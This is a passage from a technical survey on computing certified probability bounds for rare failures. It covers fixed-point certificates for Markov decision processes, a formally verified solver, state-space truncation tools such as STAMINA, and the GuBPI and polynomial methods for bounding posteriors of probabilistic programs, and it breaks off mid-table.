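Neither result is above the claimed value, so both claimed values are valid upper bounds. As in optimistic value iteration, estimates that start from 0 can never exceed values that pass this check. Chatterjee and colleagues call such a list of values a fixed-point certificate.

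If the solver had returned 3×10^-7 for the normal state, the update would have given about 3.1×10^-7 and the checker would have rejected the bound. But a rejection doesn't prove that a bound is false, because the values also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if the solver returns 0.01 for the degraded state and still 5×10^-7 for the normal one, both bounds are true, but the update at the normal state gives about 6.5×10^-7, so the certificate fails.

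For a worst-case bound in an MDP, the checker computes the average for each action and uses the largest. If an action always leads back to the same state, its average equals that state's own value, so it can't break the certificate. The check therefore doesn't depend on the solver having merged end components correctly, a step that caused wrong answers in the previous section's benchmarks.

### The extra condition for a lower bound

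The natural test for a lower bound, that one update never decreases the claimed values, is not sufficient. For example, an "idle" state that always returns to itself has a true failure probability of 0, but a claimed lower bound of 1 passes the test because the update also gives 1.

The certificate must therefore also show that failure is reachable from every state with a positive lower bound, which it does by giving each state a rank. The failed state has rank 0, and every other state's rank must be at least one more than the lowest rank among its possible next states. The idle state's only next state is itself, so no finite rank satisfies this rule. Its rank is infinite, and the checker accepts only 0 as its lower bound.

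This table gives a complete certificate for the pump.

| State | Upper bound | After update | Lower bound | After update | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5×10^-7 | 4.90×10^-7 | 3.9×10^-7 | 3.91×10^-7 | 2 |
| Degraded | 0.002 | 0.001998 | 0.00199 | 0.001993 | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

In an MDP, a lower bound on the worst case means that some strategy causes failures at least that often. The ranks then count only actions whose average is at least the claimed value, so that they follow a path such a strategy could take. Proving that a probability is below 10^-6 requires only the upper half of the certificate, which is simpler.

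An older kind of certificate, the Farkas certificate, is a solution to a set of linear inequalities. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that it bounds the probability only at the initial state, whereas a fixed-point certificate bounds it at every state. They extend Farkas certificates to combined requirements, such as serving every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01. The inequalities require a model without end components, so Baier, Chau and colleagues add a second certificate to show that the software found and merged those components correctly.

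### Getting a solver to produce valid certificates

With exact arithmetic, every upper estimate in interval iteration is a valid certificate, because each pass can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A rounding error in the last digit can break this property, and the exact checker then rejects the whole list of values. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration in Storm produced many invalid certificates. Safe rounding produced significantly more valid ones, but some still failed because Storm first converts the model's exact transition probabilities to the nearest floating-point values, and a certificate for the converted model may not hold for the original.

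Their other remedy, smoothing, moves each estimate only part of the way to its new value:

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × ordinary update

Here γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If the old upper estimate is 0.4 and the ordinary update gives 0.3, then γ = 0.9 produces 0.39. The true solution and the condition for a valid certificate stay the same. But after some point the estimates move in the right direction at every pass, so the checker is less likely to reject them over an error in the last digit.

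On a model that already converges slowly, smoothing with γ = 0.9 takes about ten times as many passes, while γ = 0.05 adds only about five per cent. Smoothing used alone worked best at γ = 0.9. When it was combined with safe rounding, the choice of γ mattered less, and γ = 0.05 gave the best overall results of the interval iteration variants.

Exact policy iteration and the combined method together account for the 396 problems, out of 447, that were certified, as mentioned in the previous section. The paper describes only 437 problems, 366 from the standard benchmark collection and 71 from other sources, and its account of the experiments doesn't explain the other ten. The success rate is about 90 per cent with either total. However, the 366 problems included only models that Storm could build within five minutes, so we can infer little from the rate about models that are hard to build.

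Producing a certificate usually took less than twice as long as an ordinary run with exact policy iteration, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Each method solved many problems that the other couldn't.

Because a checker can have bugs too, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote theirs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from its logical rules. They proved that the checker accepts only true bounds and generated a runnable program from it. The program usually took less than 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files. Adding it to exact policy iteration roughly doubled the total runtime and caused some additional problems to run out of time or memory. The certificates also exposed bugs in Storm while the developers were writing the new code, and the experiment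 produced the benchmark collection's first formally certified reference results.

### A verified solver

Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver instead of its answers. They had good reason to distrust proofs on paper. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that causes trouble on only one of the 78 benchmark models, and mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs.

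The verification starts with a proof in Isabelle/HOL that interval iteration with real numbers gives correct bounds and converges. It then replaces the real numbers with safely rounded 64-bit numbers and refines the algorithm, one proved step at a time, into LLVM code, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine code. The final theorem guarantees that the returned numbers are true lower and upper bounds, however early the program stops. It doesn't guarantee that the bounds will meet when numbers are rounded.

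In practice they did meet. The team put the code into mcsta and ran it on 49 problems with between one million and a hundred million states. Every run reached an absolute width of 10^-6 within the ten-minute limit. The verified code was about as fast as two unverified versions. It used about 20 per cent more memory than the unverified version with ordinary rounding, but so did the unverified version with safe rounding, so the proof seems to have added no overhead at run time.

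These models are larger than most that Chatterjee and colleagues could certify, but the conditions were easier. The machine had 128 GB of memory instead of a 16 GB limit, and the reported times cover only the iteration, not building or simplifying the model. An absolute width of 10^-6 is too loose for many rare events, such as the machine failure in the first section. The correctness theorem holds for any tolerance, so a user can ask for 10^-9, but the benchmark doesn't show how long that would take.

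Certificates are more convenient for developers than a verified solver, because developers can change the solver without redoing any proofs. However, checking certificates requires storing and rereading the model and its bounds, which Kohlen and colleagues expect to limit the speed of checking on large models. A verified solver avoids this step.

### What is still unverified

Neither project verified the step that expands a model written in a language such as PRISM or JANI into the MDP's list of states and transitions. Chatterjee and colleagues also leave unverified the code that exports and reads the MDP and its certificate. Kohlen and colleagues rely on mcsta's unverified parser and preprocessing, and on a short piece of unverified code that converts transition probabilities to floating-point numbers. Other work has verified some of the graph algorithms used in preprocessing, but not yet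 the complete step that merges end components. The proof by Kohlen and colleagues ends at the LLVM code, so users also have to trust the compiler and the processor.

A translation error is especially dangerous for rare events because the whole risk may depend on a few transitions. If the translator dropped the pump's transition from degraded to failed, the solver would return a failure probability of 0, and the certificate would pass because 0 is correct for the MDP that the checker received.

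Until someone verifies this step, users can build the model from the same JANI file in both Storm and mcsta and compare the state counts, transition counts and final bounds. This would catch most errors that affect only one translator, including a missing failure transition. Agreement doesn't prove that the model is correct, because the file itself may be wrong or both tools may make the same mistake in translating it.

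## Bounding models with too many states to build

The methods described so far need a complete list of the model's states. Some models have too many states to list, and others have infinitely many because nothing limits the number of requests in a queue or molecules in a cell. Truncation can still bound a failure probability in such a model. The software explores part of the state space and redirects every transition out of that part to a single extra state, where the run ends.

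Solving this finite model gives the probability of failing inside the explored part and the escape probability, which is the probability of leaving that part before failing. Runs that leave might or might not have failed later. Counting the extra state as safe assumes that none would have and gives a lower bound on the failure probability, while counting it as unsafe assumes that all would have and gives an upper bound. The interval's width therefore equals the escape probability.

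For example, suppose a server receives an average of 100 requests an hour at random times, and each request crashes it with probability 10^-9. The state is the number of requests so far, which has no upper limit. The true probability of a crash within an hour is about 10^-7. If the software explores counts up to 132, the escape probability is 9.4×10^-4, and the upper bound is about the same. Exploring up to 151 lowers the escape probability to 8.0×10^-7 and the upper bound to 9.0×10^-7, which meets a 10^-6 requirement. Exploring only up to 150 would leave an escape probability of 1.2×10^-6, which alone exceeds the requirement.

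Certifying 10^-6 therefore requires an escape probability below 10^-6, however safe the system is. If the system can also fail inside the explored part, the escape probability must be lower still, because the two probabilities are added. Forbidding a 152nd request would also make the model finite, but the result would not prove an upper bound for the original model, because it would leave out runs with more than 151 requests.

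The system never returns from the extra state, so the escape probability can only grow as the horizon gets longer. A queue that fills and empties forever will eventually exceed any limit, which makes the upper bound 1. Truncation therefore works best for events with a deadline and for runs that end.

### Light and heavy tails

To get a smaller escape probability, the software has to explore larger counts. How much larger depends on how quickly large counts become unlikely. In the server example, the number of requests follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100. The table compares this distribution with two others and gives the largest count the software has to explore for each.

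| Probability of a count above n | Limit for 10^-3 | Limit for 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson with mean 100 | 132 | 151 |
| 0.9^n | 66 | 132 |
| 1/n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the Poisson distribution, lowering the upper bound by a factor of a thousand takes only 14 per cent more states, and a limit of 170 is enough even for an escape probability of 10^-10. With the heavy-tailed distribution in the last row, the same reduction takes a thousand times as many states. Heavy tails can arise when one event triggers others, as in a cascade of faults.

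The number of separate counts often matters more than the threshold. Three Poisson counts with a limit of 132 each give 2.4 million combinations, and a limit of 151 gives 3.5 million. The three escape probabilities add up, so the limits would have to be slightly higher in practice. With seven counts, either limit gives more than 10^14 combinations. Software can explore fewer combinations by starting with the likely ones, since the counts will rarely all be high at once.

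### STAMINA

STAMINA (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) applies truncation to continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system waits a random time in each state before moving. The tool estimates the probability of reaching each state. It assigns 1 to the initial state, then divides each state's estimate among the next states in proportion to the transition probabilities. It stops exploring wherever the estimate falls below a threshold. PRISM then computes both bounds on the truncated model. If they are too far apart, STAMINA divides the threshold by 1,000 and explores further.

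The estimates can be far too low. In one run on a model of a genetic switch, the tool explored 4,820 states with a threshold of 10^-9, so the estimates at the border added up to less than 5×10^-6. The interval was a hundred times wider than that sum, but it was still correct because PRISM computes the actual escape probability without using the estimates.

*STAMINA 2.0* (Roberts, Neupane and colleagues) traces part of the problem to runs that return to a state the tool has already explored. The first version of the tool left the probability of those runs at that state, while the second passes it on. For one input change in a genetic circuit with an unwanted glitch, the first version could only narrow the probability to between 0.0060 and 0.9218, while the second narrowed it to between 0.0166 and 0.0168. For the input changes that both versions could handle, the second cut both the running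 time and the number of states explored by about 90 per cent.

The table gives three results from the 2019 paper, which used a computer with 64 GB of memory.

| Event | States | Certified interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic switch flips by mistake within a cell cycle | 4,820 | 0.013097 to 0.013609 | 2 seconds |
| Robot crosses a 64-by-64 grid before a deadline | 2.27 million | 1.46×10^-4 to 1.68×10^-4 | 13 minutes |
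| Two queues in a network of five exceed set lengths | 2.54 million | 0.819 to 0.819 | 33 minutes |

INFAMY, an older tool that explores every path to the same depth, needed 5.09 million states and 28 minutes for the robot.

Both STAMINA papers set the target width at 10^-3, a thousand times too wide for a 10^-6 requirement. The robot's interval was narrower, but at that width even a system that never failed would get an upper bound of 2.2×10^-5. Neither paper tried a target of 10^-6, so the experiments don't show that it is out of reach. In models with light tails, reaching it might take only modestly more computation. Roberts and colleagues prove that the bounds eventually converge under certain conditions, but the computer may run out of memory first.

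### Exploration guided by simulation

STAMINA doesn't handle MDPs, where the escape probability has to be small under every strategy.

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method for this case. Each new state starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The software simulates a run, favouring the actions with the highest current upper bounds. It then works backwards along the run, updating the bounds with the same averages as interval iteration. It repeats this until the bounds at the initial state are close enough. The simulated runs only determine which states the software visits, so the bounds hold whichever runs it simulates. Leaving out a subsystem that every strategy enters with probability at most 10^-8 adds at most 10^-8 to the upper bound, even if the subsystem has a billion states.

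The 2014 paper also covers systems whose transition probabilities are unknown, where the software can only sample and the guarantee is statistical. A longer version, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), corrects errors in the earlier work.

The savings vary greatly between models. In a QComp 2023 comparison on long-run average rewards, PET, a tool based on this method, explored only a very small part of one model with 119,305 states and finished in 42 seconds, about the same as Storm. On another model with 104,576 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took 5 seconds. These times are only a rough guide because an average reward is a different quantity from a failure probability, but they suggest partial exploration is worth trying mainly when the complete model won't fit in memory.

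### Dynamic fault trees

A fault tree shows how component failures combine to make the whole system fail. A dynamic fault tree also represents spare parts and the order in which components fail. As Hensel and colleagues explain, Storm accepts these trees as input. It turns them into Markov chains, which can be very large.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes how Storm can compute bounds by building only part of such a chain. For the upper bound, Storm treats every unexplored state at the border as a failure of the whole system. For the lower bound, it assumes nothing more happens from those states. It then explores more states until the interval is narrow enough.

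Truncation suits systems with reliable, independent components. Suppose a system has 20 components, each with a 10^-3 probability of failing during a mission, which gives about a million combinations of working and failed components. If the software explores only the 211 combinations with at most two failures, the escape probability is 1.1×10^-6. Allowing three failures raises the number of combinations to 1,351 and lowers the escape probability to 4.8×10^-9, which is small enough for a 10^-6 requirement. If a shared cause such as a power cut can disable many components at once, combinations with many failures become more likely and the software has to explore more of them.

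There is little published evidence of how well this works near 10^-6. In *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), Storm was used to analyse a model similar to a dynamic fault tree, giving a failure probability of 7.925×10^-3 over 1,000 hours. This took about ten seconds but used the complete chain of 16,386 states. The result lay inside the interval from another tool, FIGSEQ. QComp 2023 included two dynamic fault trees, with failure probabilities of 2.2×10^-4 and 10^-5, but all the tools that analysed them used simulation.

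Truncation isn't always necessary. In *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), Basgöze, Volk and colleagues used Storm to analyse each dynamic part of a fault tree separately and replace it with a single component that has the same failure probability. This was much faster than building one Markov chain for the whole tree.

### Chemical reaction networks with rare events

The benchmarks closest to the 10^-6 threshold are chemical reaction networks from biochemistry. Each network is a list of reactions that occur at random times and change the numbers of molecules. Andriushchenko and colleagues included three such networks in the rare-event category of QComp 2023. Taylor, Israelsen and Zhang tested the same three and a fourth in *Cycle and Commute*.

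The table combines reference values from QComp, lower bounds from Ragtimer and a two-sided bound from STAMINA. It also includes simulation estimates from 30-minute runs of the tool modes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Network and event | Reference value | Two-sided bound | Lower bound only | Simulation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and decay: a count rises from 40 to 80 | 3.06×10^-7 | None | 2.99×10^-7 in 23 seconds | 3.0×10^-7 ± 3×10^-9 |
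| Enzyme cycle: a count falls from 50 to 25 | 1.70×10^-7 | None | 4.3×10^-18 in 32 seconds | 1.8×10^-7 ± 8×10^-9 |
| Yeast polarization: a count rises from 0 to 50 | About 1.20×10^-6 | 1.64×10^-6 to 2.30×10^-5 in 2 days | 5.3×10^-26 in 126 seconds | 1.7×10^-6 ± 5×10^-8 |
| Bacterial motility: a count rises from 10 to 20 | Not given | None | 1.4×10^-9 in 35 seconds | Not given |

The simulation estimates are mostly close to the reference values, but a confidence interval can be far from the true value. On a QComp queueing benchmark with a true probability of 9.0×10^-8, the simulator DFTRES returned 1.3×10^-8 ± 5×10^-9 after 30 minutes, about a seventh of the true value. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (2025) also produces estimates, for larger networks. It trains neural networks to represent the distribution of molecule counts and then estimates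 a rare probability by sampling.

### Why lower bounds are easier

To get a lower bound, the software only has to find some runs that end in failure and add up their probabilities. It can ignore the other runs because including them could only raise the total. For an upper bound, it has to account for every run.

Ragtimer starts with a few short runs that end in failure. It then looks for reactions that can occur in a different order without preventing the failure, and adds loops of reactions that cancel each other out. On the production-and-decay network, a single run had a probability of 1.03×10^-16, and 43 more runs raised the total only to 1.34×10^-16. Reordering and loops brought the bound to 2.99×10^-7, about 98 per cent of the true value. On the enzyme cycle, the same techniques left the bound 40 billion times smaller than the true value.

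For the yeast event, *Counterexample Generation for Infinite-State Chemical Reaction Networks* (2022) reports a lower bound of 2.54×10^-90, computed in 9.4 seconds. The bound is correct and disproves the claim that the probability is at most 10^-90, but the probability could still be 10^-20 or 0.5. A lower bound therefore cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement.

Ragtimer also cannot get a useful upper bound by counting its extra state as unsafe. It keeps only the states on failing runs, and ordinary runs leave that set almost at once, so the upper bound would be close to 1. To get a useful upper bound, a tool must also keep the states on ordinary runs.

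*Rare-Event Guided Analysis of Infinite-State Chemical Reaction Networks*, by Ahmadi, Buecherl and colleagues, points out that exploring the likeliest states first can take a long time to reach a rare event. Its method uses a constraint solver to find which molecule counts are possible on failing runs up to a given length, and it also returns only a lower bound. Being slow to reach a rare event matters much less for a safety proof, which can succeed without finding a failure. If the explored states contain no failures and the probability of leaving them is 5×10^-7, the system meets a 10^-6 requirement.

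### How hard the reaction networks are

Two of the networks are small enough to solve without truncation. In the production-and-decay network, the run can stop as soon as the count reaches 80, so only 81 states matter, the counts from 0 to 79 and the target. In the enzyme cycle, the total number of molecules of each enzyme and of the substance the enzymes act on never changes, so the number of states is finite. *Efficient Stochastic Simulation of Chemical Kinetics Networks using a Weighted Ensemble* (2013) solved this network exactly with 404 states.

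The standard method for a continuous-time chain with a deadline treats every state as moving at the rate of the fastest one. The number of passes it needs is roughly that rate times the deadline, which is about 300 for the first network and 10,000 for the second. Either computation takes well under a second on models this small. A finite-model tool should therefore be able to prove that both probabilities are below 10^-6, even though the table has no two-sided bound for either.

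The yeast network is much harder. Taylor and colleagues also ran Storm on it with every count limited to 150, and Storm hadn't finished after 30 days. STAMINA's upper bound is 14 times its lower bound, but both are above 10^-6, so if they are correct, this event would violate a 10^-6 requirement.

STAMINA's lower bound of 1.64×10^-6 is above the reference value of 1.20×10^-6, so they can't both be right unless the models differ. The reference value is probably too low, because it is a statistical approximation and the estimate from modes agrees with STAMINA.

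A rough calculation suggests that a much narrower interval is possible. Only the number of receptor molecules is unbounded in this network. It starts at 50, and an average of 64 new receptors arrive within the 20-second horizon. Truncating the model at 160 receptors leaves an escape probability of about 8×10^-8. The truncated model has about 17 million states, and the larger finite-model experiments have handled models of that size.

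The main obstacle is the speed of the reaction that rejoins split proteins. It can occur 2.5 million times a second in the most extreme states, so the standard method would need about 50 million passes. At a billion transitions processed per second, these would take more than two months. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention such large differences in speed as a common problem in biochemical models. The extreme states are very unlikely, though, because the protein parts rejoin within about a millisecond. Leaving out most of those states too would shrink the model and reduce the number of passes, but slightly raise the escape probability.

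## Bounding posteriors of programs with continuous variables

Truncation works when software can list the states it keeps. A program that draws a real number between 0 and 1 has more possible states than any list can hold, so tools for such programs work with ranges of values instead. If the program also conditions on observations, the tools have to bound a ratio of two quantities, and the bounds on both can be loose.

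*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses a lost pedestrian as its main example. The pedestrian starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home on a long road, and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 km. The task is to find the posterior distribution of the starting point.

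The program can take any number of steps, so exact inference engines can't handle it. Two standard sampling methods, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers, and nothing in their output showed which was wrong. Beutner and colleagues built GuBPI, a tool that computes certified bounds for such programs. Its bounds ruled out the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples and were consistent with the importance samples.

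### How GuBPI computes its bounds

As a smaller example, suppose a machine has an unknown wear level x, which the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The machine passes an inspection with probability 1 − x, and we observe that it passed. We want the posterior probability that x is above 0.9.

The program can keep every run and weight it by how well it fits the observation, in this case by 1 − x. The average weight over all runs is the normalising constant, 0.5. If runs outside the event count as 0, the average is the event's unnormalised mass, 0.005. Dividing this mass by the normalising constant gives the posterior probability, 0.01. Weights are essential for continuous measurements, because almost no run would produce a reading of exactly 1.1 km. The weight is then the probability density of the reading, which can exceed 1. In the pedestrian program it peaks at 3.99.

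GuBPI computes its bounds in five steps.

1. It runs the program symbolically. Each random draw becomes a named unknown. At a branch, GuBPI follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. This produces a list of paths, each with its conditions, its weight formula and the value it returns.

2. It splits the range of each draw into intervals. Choosing one interval for each draw gives an interval trace, or box. For uniform draws, the volume of the box is the probability that all the draws land in it. With ten equal intervals, the wear example has ten boxes of probability 0.1.

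3. It bounds the weight on each box with interval arithmetic, which calculates with the end points of ranges. If x is between 0.3 and 0.4, then 1 − x is between 0.6 and 0.7.

4. It adds up the boxes. For a lower bound on the event's mass, it takes the boxes where the event certainly occurs and multiplies each volume by the smallest weight. For an upper bound, it takes every box where the event might occur and uses the largest weight. The boxes must not overlap for the lower bound, and they must cover everything except a set of probability zero for the upper bound.

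5. It replaces recursion that it hasn't explored. When a path passes a depth limit set by the user, GuBPI substitutes an interval type for the unfinished part. This consists of a range containing every value that part could return and a range containing every factor by which it could multiply the weight.

The unfinished part of the pedestrian's walk can add any distance from zero to infinity. If the pedestrian has already walked 1.6 km, the total will be at least that, so the weight can be at most 1.5×10^-5. After only 0.5 km, the total could still be 1.1 km, and the weight could be anything from 0 to 3.99. Cutting off a walk therefore widens the bounds much more after a few short steps than after a few long ones.

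Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds when a formula uses the same draw twice. For x between 0.2 and 0.4, it bounds x − x by −0.2 and 0.2, although x − x is always 0. Beutner and colleagues prove that the bounds can get arbitrarily close to the true value if the program stops with probability 1, uses each draw at most once in any condition, weight or returned value, and applies only reasonably well-behaved functions. The upper bound may need infinitely many boxes if the weight can grow without limit.

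GuBPI also has a shortcut for conditions and weights that depend on a linear expression, such as the total of several steps. It splits the range of that total instead of the range of every step, then computes the volume of the polytope (a shape with flat sides) corresponding to each piece. Computing these volumes takes a lot of computation, but the shortcut needs far fewer pieces.

### How the normalising constant widens a posterior bound

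The upper bound on a posterior probability has the lower bound on the normalising constant as its denominator, and the lower bound has the constant's upper bound. Loose bounds on the constant therefore widen the posterior interval at both ends. The table shows this for the wear example, where the true posterior probability is 0.01.

| Boxes | Mass of the event | Normalising constant | Posterior probability |
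|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.0223 |
| 100 | 0.0045 to 0.0055 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.0089 to 0.0112 |
| 1,000 | 0.00495 to 0.00505 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.00989 to 0.01012 |

With ten boxes, the normalising constant is uncertain by 10 per cent in each direction, so even if the mass were known to be exactly 0.005, the posterior interval would run from 0.0091 to 0.0112.

If the lower bound on the normalizing constant is too low by some factor, the upper bound on a rare event's posterior probability rises by the same factor. Suppose the event's mass is at most 4×10^-10 and the true constant is 10^-3. If the tool proves that the constant is at least 8×10^-4, the posterior probability is at most 5×10^-7, which meets a 10^-6 requirement. If it can prove only 2×10^-4, the upper bound is 2×10^-6 and the certification fails, even though the bound on the event's mass hasn't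 changed.

Programs with many observations are especially prone to this because their weights are products. If interval arithmetic underestimates each of 20 factors by 10 per cent, it underestimates the product by a factor of more than eight. In the worst case, the lower bound on the normalising constant is 0, which makes the upper bound on the posterior infinite.

Some programs have no well-defined posterior to bound. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) gives an example that draws a variance X from a gamma distribution with a random shape parameter, then observes exactly 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance X. Each run is weighted by the density at 0, 1/√(2πX), which grows without limit as X approaches 0. If the shape parameter can be 1/2 or less, the average weight is infinite.

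Changing a density at a single point doesn't change the distribution it describes, so the weight for a reading of exactly 0 in this example is partly a convention. A certified posterior bound therefore applies to the density formula in the program, and somebody still has to check that this formula describes the real observation.

### Results against an earlier tool

Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013), in *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, had already computed guaranteed intervals for programs without weights. Their tool analyses a finite set of paths and bounds the event's probability on each one. It then adds the total probability of the remaining paths to the upper bound, much as truncation adds the escape probability. This method doesn't work with weights, because an omitted path of probability 10^-8 could have a weight of a million and contribute 0.01.

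Beutner and colleagues ran GuBPI on 18 queries from the 2013 benchmarks. The table shows eight of them, with the program names shortened.

| Query | 2013 tool | Time | GuBPI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tug-of-war, Q1 | 0.6126 to 0.6227 | 1.29 s | 0.6134 to 0.6135 | 0.72 s |
| herman-3 | 0.3750 to 0.4091 | 0.47 s | 0.3749 to 0.3751 | 124 s |
| ex-cart, Q3 | 0.0000 to 0.1150 | 0.15 s | 0.0000 to 0.0001 | 67.4 s |
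| ex-fig6, Q3 | 0.4314 to 2.0155 | 1.51 s | 0.7438 to 0.7668 | 24.7 s |
| ex-fig6, Q4 | 0.4400 to 3.0956 | 3.96 s | 0.8682 to 0.9666 | 27.4 s |
| ex-book, Q2 | 0.3365 to 0.3848 | 10.3 s | 0.4137 to 0.4138 | 8.01 s |
| ex-ckd-epi, Q1 | 0.5515 to 0.5632 | 0.15 s | 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 0.86 s |
| ex-ckd-epi, Q2 | 0.3019 to 0.3149 | 0.08 s | 0.0003 to 0.0004 | 0.84 s |

GuBPI's intervals are much tighter than the 2013 tool's. Fourteen of the 18 have a printed width of 0.0001 or 0.0002, while the 2013 tool's narrowest is 0.0056. GuBPI's widest interval, 0.8682 to 0.9666, is for the probability that a count is at most 8, in a program where its intervals widened steadily as the count increased. GuBPI was faster on only four queries, and its times ranged from 0.18 to 124 seconds.

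None of these results certifies a probability below 10^-6. The smallest printed upper bound is 0.0001, for the third ex-cart query, although bounds are printed to only four decimals and the actual value may be lower. Most of the other events are common, so no correct tool could bound their probabilities below 10^-6.

Beutner and colleagues mark the last three queries in the table as contradictions because the two tools' intervals don't overlap. To find out which tool was right, they simulated a million samples in Anglican, a probabilistic programming system. The estimates fell inside GuBPI's intervals and outside those of the 2013 tool. A simulation of this size is easily accurate enough to distinguish 0.41 from 0.38, or 0.0003 from 0.55. It can't confirm the last digit of GuBPI's interval for ex-book, because its error there is around 0.001.

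They don't mark a fourth contradiction, on the first ex-book query, where the 2013 tool gave 0.6633 to 0.7234 and GuBPI gave 0.7417 to 0.7418. At least one "guaranteed" interval was therefore wrong on each of four of the 18 queries, unless the two tools were analysing slightly different programs. A million samples couldn't settle such a dispute about an event of probability 10^-6, because the event would occur about once.

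### Growth with the number of draws

GuBPI took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional mixture model, in which the data come from two overlapping normal distributions. The two-dimensional version took four hours, about 370 times as long. The pedestrian program took 84 minutes. GuBPI used one core of a server with 32 GB of memory.

Beutner and colleagues compared these times with those of simulation-based calibration, a statistical check that reruns a sampler on many sets of simulated data. It detected the sampler's error in 1 hour on the one-dimensional mixture model, which was slower than GuBPI, and in 1.5 hours on the two-dimensional model, which was faster. On the pedestrian program it was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and they estimated that a proper run would take more than 300 hours.

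A program can also have too many paths to analyze. Each step of the pedestrian's walk can go either way, so 20 steps allow about a million sequences of directions. GuBPI couldn't list all the paths of the full ckd-epi program in a reasonable time, even though it has no loops. The 2013 tool does better on such programs because it selects only some of the paths.

Suppose a program has one continuous variable, x, and the weight is x itself. If a uniform grid divides the range into n equal boxes, the largest and smallest weights in each box differ by 1/n, so the upper and lower bounds on the average weight also differ by 1/n. Bounds that differ by 10^-6 therefore require a million boxes.

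In three dimensions, suppose the weight is the average of three draws. On a box with sides of 1/n, the largest and smallest weights again differ by 1/n. Bounds 10^-6 apart therefore require a million intervals along each axis, or 10^18 boxes. At a billion boxes a second, the one-dimensional calculation would take a millisecond and the three-dimensional one about 32 years. GuBPI's linear shortcut would avoid needing so many boxes for an average, but not for a weight such as the product of the three draws, which would require about 4×10^17.

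Bounding the probability of a rare event may take far fewer boxes if the grid is uneven. Suppose a system fails when three uniform draws add up to less than 0.01, which has probability 1.7×10^-7. Three large boxes cover all the cases in which at least one draw is above 0.01, and the system can't fail in any of them. The remaining cube has sides of 0.01. Cutting it in half along each axis gives eight small boxes. In four of them, at least two draws are above 0.005, so the system can't fail. The other four have a total volume of 5×10^-7. These 11 boxes bound the failure probability below 10^-6, while a uniform grid of boxes as small as the smallest ones would have eight million.

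The linear shortcut could compute this probability directly, but uneven boxes can also be used for curved failure regions. The software has to find where failure is possible and concentrate its boxes there. GuBPI's linear method instead cuts each range into equal pieces, and Beutner and colleagues list other ways of splitting as future work. Uneven boxes would help less if many combinations of draws could cause failure.

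### Polynomial bounds

Instead of using boxes to cover infinitely many states, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for a polynomial that bounds the average final weight from every state of a loop. Their paper, *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, appeared at a conference in 2024.

For example, suppose a program starts each round with a value x. With probability 1/2 it stops and uses x as the weight; otherwise it halves x and continues. Take 0.7x as a candidate upper bound on the average final weight. Averaging the weight if the program stops and the candidate's value if it continues gives 0.5x + 0.5 × 0.35x = 0.675x. This is never above 0.7x when x is non-negative, so the candidate is an upper bound (the exact value is 2x/3). If the program first draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, the normalising constant is at most 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

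This is the same test a fixed-point certificate has to pass in a finite model, except that one inequality now covers infinitely many states. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound if the program stops with probability 1 and its weights are bounded. Requiring the program to stop rules out endless loops like the "idle" state, which made the simple test for lower bounds fail in finite models.

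For a realistic program, the user chooses the highest power allowed in the polynomial, and an optimiser searches for the coefficients that give the tightest polynomial satisfying the inequality. Polynomials fit well only over a limited range, so Wang and colleagues restrict the pedestrian program to positions and total distances of at most 5 km. A walk that leaves this range has covered at least 5 km, and its weight is at most 2.1×10^-330. They also divide the starting points into 60 pieces, find separate polynomials for each piece, and integrate the results to get the two masses needed for the posterior.

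The method can also handle weights above 1 inside a loop, which occur in models of how species evolve. These weights can make the normalising constant infinite. For example, if a loop continues with probability 1/2 and multiplies the weight by 3 each time, the average contribution grows by a factor of 1.5 per round and the sum diverges. Wang and colleagues therefore require the probability of a long run to shrink faster than the weight can grow.

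On eight programs with a score at the end, including the pedestrian and six variants of it, the polynomial method was between 1.7 and 15 times as fast as GuBPI. The gain was smallest on the original pedestrian program, which took the polynomial method 53 minutes and GuBPI 88. GuBPI's upper bounds were slightly tighter for starting points within 0.7 km of home, and the polynomial bounds were tighter further out. On four variants, GuBPI's lower bound on the normalising constant was 0, so its posterior bounds ran from 0 to infinity, while the polynomial method gave finite bounds.

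The table shows results on five queries about loops. The growing-walk bounds are for unnormalised mass, and each simulation used a million samples.

| Query | GuBPI | Time | Polynomial method | Time | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cav-ex-7, Q1 | 0.7381 to 1.0000 | 39 s | 0.9698 to 1.0000 | 15 s | 0.9938 |
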